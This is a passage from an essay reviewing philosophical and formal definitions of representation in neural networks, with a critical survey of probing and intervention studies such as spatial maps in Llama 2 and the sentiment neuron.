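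The threshold can also exclude too much. A glider gun is a structure that emits a stream of gliders. If one forms, its gliders are real, but they didn't arise from the random starting grid as the explanation requires, so the method flags them. It therefore detects unusual events, when the scientists wanted to detect gliders. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of sensors A and B firing, which would be the glider in flight, since whatever made the glider came earlier. ARC isn't sure this will work. Another technical problem is that any new case has some property that was rare in training, and an explanation restricted to cases without that property would reject it. ARC hopes to block such restrictions but hasn't shown how.

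ARC also applies the approach to strawberries. A strawberry that a robot picks from a field counts as a strawberry, but an atom-for-atom copy doesn't, because its redness, seeds and flavour occur together due to a copying machine rather than for the usual reason. Wentworth concludes that a ship rebuilt exactly, down to its molecules, is the same ship because all the information carries over. The cases aren't quite parallel, since one concerns a kind and the other an individual. Still, the approaches disagree about whether what matters is a normal causal history, as in ARC's, or preserved structure, as in Wentworth's. A perfect replica of the Golden Gate Bridge would bring out this disagreement.

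To say that the scientists' model has a concept of gliders, the surplus of A-B patterns should, at a minimum, arise inside the model through something that behaves as a glider does. The scientists could check this by placing a block of live cells on the diagonal in the model's grid. A should still fire, and B usually should not. They could not run this test on the trivial program, because it has no diagonal to block.

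Passing that test would show that gliders occur in the model, but the model might still lack a concept of them. Gliders are patterns that can appear anywhere in the simulated grid, just as in the real one, and no single internal state marks their presence. Millikan ties having a concept of something to being able to re-identify it and keep learning about it. To meet her standard, a model would need a state that became active for gliders wherever they appeared, including those from a gun, and its other computations would have to use that state. A researcher searching the simulation for a glider feature might find none, even though gliders fully explain what the simulation does.

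## Formal definitions of representation for neural networks

Fodor, Millikan and the other philosophers try to work out a state's target from facts about causes, selection or predictions. The definitions that researchers have since written for neural networks instead start with a target the researcher proposes, and provide tests of whether some internal state represents it.

"Represents" is the usual word in this literature, but machine learning practitioners often call any intermediate activation a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding) and *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) adopt the stricter sense from cognitive science, in which the fact that a system represents something helps explain what it does.

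Harding has three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property of its inputs:

- information: the activations carry information about the property;
- use: the network uses that information to perform its task;
- misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

She treats these as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Yetman has four conditions. A system's internal state R represents something, z, if:

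- R carries information about z;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables the system's robust z-related behaviour;
- R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

He claims only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient for a state to represent z. A state that fails one of them might still represent z, and he doubts that anyone could give a complete analysis of the concept.

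### The sentiment neuron

A network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews is a useful example for comparing the definitions. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), Radford et al. found a single neuron whose activation predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best existing methods. They then fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text. Human judges found the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one.

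The neuron might track the writer's feelings, the opinion that the review expresses, or just the balance of words like "great" and "refund".

### Carrying information

Like Usher, Harding measures information as mutual information, here between a property, T, and the network's activations at some layer, h. This is hard to calculate when h has thousands of dimensions, but a probe gives a lower limit. A probe's cross-entropy loss is the average surprise of the true labels under the probabilities it assigned. That average can't be lower than H(T | h), the uncertainty about T that remains once you know the activations, so the mutual information is at least H(T), the uncertainty without them, minus the loss. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, which makes H(T) one bit. If a probe's average loss on new reviews is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about sentiment.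 Harding considers the criterion met if researchers can find a probe whose loss on unseen inputs falls below some threshold.

Yetman requires only that the mutual information be greater than zero, which is true of almost any two things that have some connection. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the concepts of representation in several fields into three levels and places this idea at Level 1. At that level, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so your heart rate and your excitement represent each other. As with Dretske's indication, a Level 1 representation cannot be wrong. It also does not pick out a single target. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of surface texture, all at once.

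Neuroscientists have tried to be more discriminating. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate four things that a study might show about a brain response, and three of them have formulas. With F for the feature's activation, T for the target, and N for anything else that varies:

- sensitivity = I(T; F) / H(T)
- specificity = I(T; F) / H(F)
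- invariance = 1 − I(N; F | T) / H(F | T)

All three run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high when you can infer the target from the feature, and specificity is high when you can infer the feature's activation from the target. Invariance is high when, for a given state of the target, N makes no further difference to the feature. (The fourth dimension, functionality, is about use.)

The feature that fired for 100 horses and 20 cows at night in 1,000 scenes has a sensitivity to horses of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.74, which seem fairly high. But its invariance to cows at night is 0, because those cows account for all the variation in its firing in the scenes without horses. Invariance therefore shows the fault more clearly than the other two scores do, but a researcher can calculate it only after thinking to check for cows at night.

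### A format the network can read

Information can be present in a form that nothing downstream can use. Baker and colleagues give the example of signals leaving the retina, which contain enough information to identify an object but need much more processing by the brain before the object's identity is easy to extract. Information can also be easy to use but irrelevant to the system's goals. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a very accessible form, though texture doesn't help the rat find the cheese. At Level 2, a representation must contain information relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format the system could use, or both.

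Yetman's second condition is that the information must be exploitable. For example, he can exploit the information in a map of Toronto because he can navigate by it. If he could only use the map to soak up spilled milk, he would be using the paper rather than the information.

Harding deals with format through her choice of probes. A probe stands in for the ways a network's later layers might read the activations, though those layers work on many properties at once and don't contain a probe for any single property. Some probes are implausible stand-ins. Activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe can compute the property on its own. Harding suggests admitting only linear probes, or only the smallest probe that achieves a given level of success, but she considers both limits provisional and the full list of plausible probes an open problem.

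### Being used

Harding tests whether a network uses information about a property by asking whether its output would get worse if its activations carried less of that information but were otherwise unchanged. This requires measuring both the information in the activations and the quality of the output.

A single list of activations doesn't vary, so it has no mutual information with anything. It carries information only relative to some way of reading it, and Harding takes the certainty of a probe's prediction as the measure. An edit *a* to the activations reduces the information about T if, for every plausible and successful probe g,

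H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Suppose a network is processing "the man with the children", and a probe assigns a 99% probability to the subject being singular. The entropy of that prediction is 0.08 bits. An edit that lowered the probability to 50% would raise the entropy to one bit, which is more than the condition requires.

For the second half, the edit has to leave other properties alone. If g_Y is a plausible probe for some other property Y, then

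D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without this control, an edit meant to remove the number of the subject might also scramble what the activations carry about the sentence's grammatical structure, and the researcher would blame the wrong property for the damage.

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the edited activations. To show that the network uses the property, the edit has to make the output worse in a way that fits that property. If the network gave "is" 99% and "are" 1% before the edit and gives them 50% each afterwards, it was using the subject's grammatical number. If it now gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its prediction may be worse, but the favored verb still agrees with the subject, so the edit has evidently disturbed something else.

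No experiment can fully meet these conditions, since they cover every plausible probe and every other property. Harding treats them as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. One common method removes all the information about the property that a linear probe can extract. This is more than she requires, and it may damage information about other properties. She instead proposes adjusting the activations in small steps and penalizing any change in the predictions of probes for other properties.

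Yetman divides use into two conditions. The role condition requires R to be a working part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. In his example, a map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map doesn't represent the ink. Without such a condition, nearly everything would represent nearly everything else. Pohl and colleagues' functionality and Baker and colleagues' third level also require a downstream causal effect. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that merely receives spillover from the area that registers whether an apple is ripe. Its activity would predict whether a person eats the apple, but altering that activity wouldn't change the choice.

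The condition on behaviour requires that R enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never occur. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions. We can explain every case by saying that the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, whereas an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ each time. Yetman therefore objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it should also explain every other trip they could make across the city.

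How robust a network's behaviour is depends on the tests used. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that the language model BERT, when asked whether one sentence follows from another, relied on shortcuts such as answering yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. This shortcut works on the common test sets but fails on one designed to detect it. Yetman accepts that BERT's behaviour is robust relative to the common tests but not to a wider range, and he thinks all explanations depend on context in this way. That is reasonable, but it means researchers should report the range of tests along with the claim.

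### Being wrong

Harding's third criterion turns error into something measurable. She imagines that BERT, after training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and that someone explains this by saying that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test the explanation, a researcher edits the activations so that the plausible probes move towards the true label while probes for other properties stay put. If p is the true set of probabilities, which here gives 100% to "noun", the edit must satisfy

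D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

Suppose a word is a noun but a probe gives "noun" a probability of only 10%, a loss of 3.3 bits. Editing the activations so that the probe gives "noun" 60% reduces the loss to 0.7 bits. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

Yetman's definition of representation leaves out misrepresentation. Harding follows Shea in requiring that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure, but Yetman thinks this requirement is too strong. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round and makes only half the turns it indicates will get lost every time, but they still have a map. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still work for a driver who stays on them. Yetman therefore ties representation to robust behaviour, whether that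 behaviour succeeds or fails.

His cases are a problem for Harding's test, because correcting an error improves the output only if the error was making it worse. But they don't show that something can represent without being able to be wrong, because the map with the wrong side streets is still wrong even if the driver never leaves the highway.

The omission matters for the bridge feature, which Yetman says appears to meet all four of his conditions. He stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only text. Strong activation of the feature carries information about both the bridge and text about it, and clamping the feature changes behaviour related to both. So if the conditions are sufficient, the feature can represent both, and the conditions don't determine which of its activations are mistakes.

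### The world behind the data

Harding's properties are properties of inputs, so on her account the sentiment neuron's target would be some property of the review. Li and colleagues make room for the writer. They distinguish four stages:

W → X → Z → Y

The world, W, produces data, X, through an observation process, α. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into an internal state, Z, and the second part, f₂, turns that state into an output, Y. For a robot vacuum cleaner, W is the living room, X is the picture from its camera and Y is the signal to its motors.

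Let M be a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains M as a "world model" if, for every state of the world w,

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

On the left, φ₁ gives the description directly from the world. On the right, the network processes an observation of the world, and g reads the description from the network's state. Li and colleagues expect the two sides to agree only approximately in practice.

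Both φ₁ and g have to be simple. If g could be any function, a researcher could always succeed by defining M as whatever g produced. For g, "simple" might mean that it is linear, or that it reads the value of one neuron. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, which starts from the real world. Li and colleagues suggest that it could mean a description people can understand, but they admit that this is vague.

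For the sentiment neuron, W includes the reviewers and their emotions, X is the text of their reviews, M is the writer's sentiment, and g reads that neuron. The definition suggests an account of error, although Li and colleagues don't develop one. If a customer who hates a kettle writes a sarcastic rave about it and the neuron registers it as positive, the two sides of the equation differ.

But φ₁ here is sentiment as labelled by people, who have only the text of the reviews to go on. If a labeller missed the sarcasm, the label would be wrong in the same way as the neuron's activation, and the equation would seem to hold. The agreement between the neuron and the labels therefore shows that the neuron matches the tone of the text as readers judge it. To show that the neuron models how the writers felt, someone would have to find out their feelings separately, for instance by asking them.

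Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function k could read the same description straight from the data, so that k(x) = g(f₁(x)). This requirement is stricter than it looks, because the data may already contain the description. Tables of how often words occur near each other, for example, contain rough linear patterns for relationships such as country and capital. Similarly, if *n* numbers describe the state of a changing physical system, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole state, though in a distorted form. A network given seven such readings of a system described by three numbers would therefore usually already have the state in its input.

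A world model is "emergent" if no simple function k of the network's output f₂(z) satisfies k(f₂(z)) = g(z). Sentiment is not emergent in a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, because the network must have sentiment somewhere inside it to produce the labels, and finding it there would be no surprise.

Finally, a world model is "causal" if it governs some aspect of what the network produces. Let A be that aspect, such as the tone of the generated text, and let k now be the function that reads A from the output, such as a human judge. The model is causal if there is a function φ₂ such that

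k(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

and the aspect actually varies. If M determines the entire output, the model is causally complete, which Li and colleagues think is possible for small networks that do arithmetic but unlikely for ChatGPT. An equation like this could hold by mere correlation, so they suggest checking it on internal states that no input would produce, as happens when a researcher sets a neuron by hand.

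As with the gliders, good predictions are not enough to establish a world model, so a program that looks up tic-tac-toe positions in a table has no model of the game. A network might have a world model for only some subjects. The paper calls this a "local" world model and suggests that it is probably the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

### Testing the neuron against each definition

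The table uses the two results that Li and colleagues describe: the neuron predicts sentiment, and fixing its value changes the tone of the text.

| Condition | What it requires of the neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harding: information | a probe can read sentiment from it | met |
| Harding: use | removing its information, and nothing else, makes predictions worse in the expected way | partly supported |
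| Harding: misrepresentation | correcting it on a misread review improves the predictions | open |
| Yetman: information, exploitability | it carries information that later computation can use | met |
| Yetman: behaviour, role | it helps produce sentiment-related text across varied conditions | role met, robustness open |
| Li and colleagues: world model | its value matches a simple description of the writer's sentiment | met for labels, open for feelings |
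| Li and colleagues: learned | no equally simple function of the text would do | open |
| Li and colleagues: emergent | no simple function of the predicted character would do | open, but likely |
| Li and colleagues: causal | it governs the tone of the output | met |
| Pohl and colleagues: sensitivity | sentiment can be inferred from it | met |
| Pohl and colleagues: specificity, invariance | little except sentiment changes it | open |
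| Pohl and colleagues: functionality | later processing uses it | met |
| Baker and colleagues: Levels 1 to 3 | it carries information, in a usable form, and has an effect | met at each level |

Harding's criterion of use is only partly supported because fixing the neuron at zero or one imposes a sentiment instead of removing information about sentiment. Without probes for other properties, we also can't tell what else changed. Li and colleagues mention a 2019 paper by Donnelly and Roegiest that raises questions about the neuron's role in prediction, but they find its results unclear.

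Whether the neuron's model was learned depends on which functions of the text count as being as simple as g. Since g reads one neuron, a strictly equivalent function would read one character of the review. A single character isn't enough to tell whether a customer is happy, so by that standard the network learned its model. A function that could count words would predict happiness far better, and much less of the neuron's success could then be attributed to what the network learned.

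### Individual objects and time

The targets in these definitions are mostly properties. Harding's targets are finite sets of labels, such as parts of speech. Pohl and colleagues' examples are variables such as a pattern's orientation or an object's category. Yetman lets the target z be anything, including an object, but applies the same conditions to an object such as a bridge as to a property such as a colour.

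Being about a particular object can be treated as a property of a text, with a label such as "is about the Golden Gate Bridge". Texts about a replica then get a different label, and a feature that responds to both kinds of text misclassifies the ones about the replica. However, the hardest step is identifying which bridge each text is about, and the labeller must do this before the definition can be applied. The definition only tests whether the feature's responses match the labels.

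The definitions also leave out time. Harding attaches a label to each input and averages a probe's loss over all inputs. A feature could therefore score perfectly on every passage of a novel that concerns the bridge, even if nothing in the network connected one passage with the next. Li and colleagues' equation applies to one state of the world at a time, and they leave the effects of actions on that state for later work. Suppose two identical robot vacuums in a living room swap places. A floor plan that shows a vacuum in each spot is correct both before and after, so a network could match it without keeping track of which vacuum is which. To cover tracking, the definitions would need a condition that relates the network's states at different times, for example that the network still associates what it learned about a vacuum with that vacuum after it moves.

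### The choice of variables

In all these tests, a researcher chooses the variables, and the result can depend on that choice. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with the search for a brain response that represents how ripe an apple is. Suppose that in one variety every red apple is ripe and no green apple is. A neuron that responds to red then has a sensitivity to ripeness of 1. In another variety, half the apples of each colour are ripe, and the same neuron's sensitivity to ripeness is 0. A researcher who tested only the first variety and didn't consider colour as a variable would wrongly conclude that the neuron represents ripeness.

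Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of a LLaMA language model to separate true statements from false ones, using six sets of statements. The probes did well until they were tested on negated versions of the same statements, where their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the original sets.

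Yetman replies that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if only through something correlated with it. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns on the retina, yet the brain uses their firing as information about objects. This reply answers the objection for his first condition, but it doesn't establish tracking, which requires the feature to vary with the target itself. The comparison with vision also depends on how the rest of the brain uses the signal, and a similar use would have to be shown case by case for a language model.

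Harding's practical answer is to control for a long list of other properties, including ones that match no human concept, since extra probes take little work once a network's activations have been recorded. To protect properties nobody thought of, researchers can choose the smallest edit that works. They can also look for inputs on which two candidate properties differ, such as the second variety of apples, which separates ripeness from colour. If nothing separates the two properties, Harding is willing to say that it is indeterminate which one the activations represent. These steps reduce the researcher's influence but don't remove it, because a list of alternatives is never complete.

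A more ambitious reply is that the network itself restricts the choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the internal structure of a network that generalises to new data is an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's actual ones. Two explanations might predict the same outputs even though only one is faithful. If this is right, researchers can be wrong about which variables a network computes, and can discover that they are wrong.

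But this kind of faithfulness concerns the inside of the network. It could show that a pattern is a real unit in the computation, and so a good candidate for a feature. It can't show what the feature tracks, because explanations that label the pattern "ripeness" or "colour" can predict exactly the same activations at every layer. To choose between the labels, a researcher still needs examples where ripeness and colour differ, such as ripe green apples.

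## What decoding studies show about information

A probe is often the first test of a proposed target, because it needs only labelled inputs and recorded activations. Its success shows only that a layer contains the information in readable form. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a probe predicts from one layer whether a language model will refuse a request. That layer might still not represent refusal, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

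### A map of the world in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map inside Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They compiled three lists of places with their coordinates, and three lists of people, works and headlines with their dates. They ran each name through the model and saved the activations at the name's last token, at every layer. Then they fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

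‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A holds the activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training names. Multiplying a new name's activations by W gives the probe's prediction.

They measured accuracy on names the probe hadn't seen. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that. They also used a "proximity error", because missing by 500 km matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. For each place, this is the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

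| Names | Number | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error with a whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
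| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy noticeably.

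The last column addresses an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raise themselves. Suppose the model has only a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan". A probe could still produce a good map by weighting each direction by that country's latitude and adding up the results, but the geometry would come from the probe's labels and not from the model. So they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. The error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might have directions for regions that cross borders.

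They also found single neurons whose activity followed location or date. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they set one neuron at a time to zero and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one "space neuron", all ten were about climate, and in seven the model failed to predict a code from the Köppen climate classification. For another, the word it failed to predict was usually "Europe" or a part of it. When they fixed a "time neuron" at different values, the model's prediction of the decade of a song, film or book changed. These neurons affect the output, but the first space neuron might track climate and the second might track whether a place is in Europe, both of which are correlated with location.

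### How much of the work the probe does

Because a probe learns from labels, it may learn the task itself instead of showing that the network had already learned it. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a control task when probing ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

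Hewitt and Liang compared two probes that predicted part-of-speech tags about equally well but differed in selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. On another task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

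Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify each word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but gets one fixed tag in the control, so the control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags and so seemed unselective, although other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. This criticism of how people read the scores seems right to me, because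 if activations make each word easy to identify, they help with any labelling of words, random or not.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe has to memorise a great deal, the message is long even when the probe is accurate.

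### The map in the text

Even a perfectly selective probe may find a map that the network did little to create. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur near each other contain rough linear patterns that extend to geography, so showing that Llama 2's map is learned in their sense would take more work. A 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues found that three earlier language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that such studies used only a few hundred cities and much smaller models.

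Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the counts contain a map. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. They assume that, for place names, only the distance d between the places matters:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(dᵢⱼ)

Methods like word2vec learn the strongest patterns in the table of these co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced places, these patterns are waves across the map. The strongest waves vary slowly, for example from high in the east to low in the west, and weaker ones vary faster. A linear probe can estimate a place's coordinates by adding waves together, and each additional wave makes the estimate more accurate. On a two-dimensional map, quadrupling the number of waves halves the limit they derive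 for the squared error. American states aren't evenly spaced, but the patterns the theory predicts for them roughly match those in both word vectors and a large language model.

The map doesn't depend on place names occurring together. In a parallel experiment with the calendar, Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the counts for English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their co-occurrences with a handful of seasonal words were enough to produce it. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August".

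These statistics come from the world. People write about skiing in December because that is when it snows. So the map may still depend on real places even if co-occurrence explains it. But the co-occurrence argument does undermine the step from finding a readable map to concluding that the network has worked out where things are. Two candidate targets remain, a place's location and the vocabulary that goes with that location. Text can also encode the layout of a fictional place, as Louwerse and Benesh reported in 2012 for Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

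### How much better the network's map is

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran the analysis on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, using fixed word vectors in place of Llama 2's activations. It represented each name as the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. In the same study, the smallest Llama 2 model reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for years of death.

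Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place's name rose or fell with the place's coordinates, to see what a probe could be using in the word vectors. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these similarities give a fair idea of a place's longitude, even though none of the words refers to longitude.

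An average of word vectors can't tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors that belong to whole Wikipedia articles, which a simple algorithm had built from the words around links to each article and from the other articles it links with. Where such vectors existed, the comparison was closer:

| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
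|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors have an unfair advantage because the place is already identified for them and the test data also comes from Wikipedia. They still show that fixed word associations are enough for most of the accuracy once the right place or person is known. Llama 2 is more precise on places, with a typical error less than a third of theirs.

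Much of Llama 2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for places in its country gives an R² of 0.96, which is higher than Llama 2's. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for averaged word vectors. However, Barenholtz also removed from Llama 2's activations everything that a place's country could predict, and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with latitude within countries. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered this only to 0.46. This is the best evidence in the study that Llama 2's activations contain more geographic information than the word vectors do, although richer word associations might still explain it.

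When Barenholtz also held out whole continents, predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average position, including those from Llama 2, whose median error in longitude for the Americas was about 152 degrees. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a single country, its neighbours remained in the training data, so a probe could place Portugal by what it shares with Spain. A missing continent has far fewer such neighbours. The failure isn't decisive, though, because longitude wraps around the Earth, while a linear probe has to treat it as a line with two ends. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that one model's vectors for place names capture this circular structure. A linear probe trained without the Americas might therefore misplace them even if Llama 2 represented the globe perfectly.

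To adapt Hewitt and Liang's control, a researcher could shuffle the countries, for example by swapping Peru and France, while keeping the arrangement of cities within each country, and then train a new probe on the false map. If the new probe did as well as the original, the layout of the countries would have come from the labels. Giving every place random coordinates wouldn't work, because no probe could then predict the location of a place it hadn't seen.

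Another reply to the co-occurrence argument is that the network uses its map. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations for a city away from the values a probe associated with its true coordinates. The model became much worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. The experiment shows that something along the probe's directions affects the model's answers, but a model that stored only countries would also get worse. Asking which of two cities in the same country lies further north would be more informative.

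### Probes in newer models

Some more recent studies handle these two problems better than others. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) addresses them by comparing the trained network with an untrained copy. A linear probe on the trained network predicted the coordinates of unseen Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988. On a copy with random weights, the R² was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. An untrained network can only pass on structure that is already in its input, so about half of the variation in the coordinates was available without training the network. The paper doesn't show that the network uses the layout the probe recovered, although it gives separate evidence that the network uses spatial information about its destination.

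*From Text to Space* (2025) describes the same five-by-five grid to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in six text formats, and trains a probe on one format before testing it on the others. Probes can decode the layout from the activations, but the encoding is mostly specific to each format, with some transfer between similar formats. A feature that tracked position on the grid should depend less on how the text describes the grid.

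*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to check the capacity of its probes on the same Llama model and on Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model solve the task when inserted into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed just by reading a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Their target isn't an object in the world, but the same method would work for one if the labels were shuffled within whatever group the probe might be exploiting, such as places in the same country. By contrast, *Can LLMs Learn to Map the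 World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reads coordinates with a nonlinear probe, the kind that Hewitt and Liang found least selective, and tests it on a random tenth of the places, most of which presumably have close neighbours in the training set.

Other studies combine probing with interventions on the model's activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered a model along directions found by probing for the positions of objects, and the model named the intended direction 74.3% of the time. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes for spatial variables reached an R² of only 0.37 to 0.40, yet replacing activations reliably shifted the model's answers. So a network may use information that a probe decodes poorly, whereas no one has shown that a network uses the nearly perfect map of Manhattan.

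The co-occurrence problem also arises for targets such as emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which emotion a character in a story feels, even though the stories never name it. Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on stories that another model had written to the same instructions. The vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Leaving out the word "desperate" still leaves words about arrest, unemployment and divorce. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same, and Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test those.

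### What a probe can rule out

A feature can't track something it carries no information about, so a failed probe can count against a tracking claim. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recovered little from a model's activations about where New York City's landmarks are. The nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one, and telling the model that the places were in New York hardly helped. Anyone who claimed that these activations track the landmarks' positions would have to argue that the information is there in a form neither probe can read.

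Stronger refutations come from cases where a target appears without the things that usually accompany it. Barenholtz recommends testing places whose location differs from what their names suggest, such as London Bridge. An American businessman bought the nineteenth-century bridge in 1968, and its stonework now stands in Lake Havasu City, Arizona. A researcher could give a model a passage about that bridge as it is today, without naming its new location, and check where the probe places it. If the probe places it in London, its directions don't track where this bridge stands. Placing it in Arizona would be consistent with tracking but wouldn't establish it, because people who write about the rebuilt bridge also write about deserts and the Colorado River, and a vector made from those words would probably point to Arizona too.

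## What intervention studies show about counterfactual dependence

Most intervention studies keep the passage the same and change the model's activations. They test whether the output depends on the feature, that is, whether the model would have written something else if the feature had been in a different state. Other experiments change the passage, for example to one about London Bridge in Arizona, and don't alter the model. These test whether the feature depends on its target, that is, whether the feature would have been in a different state if the bridge had been elsewhere. Papers often fail to distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

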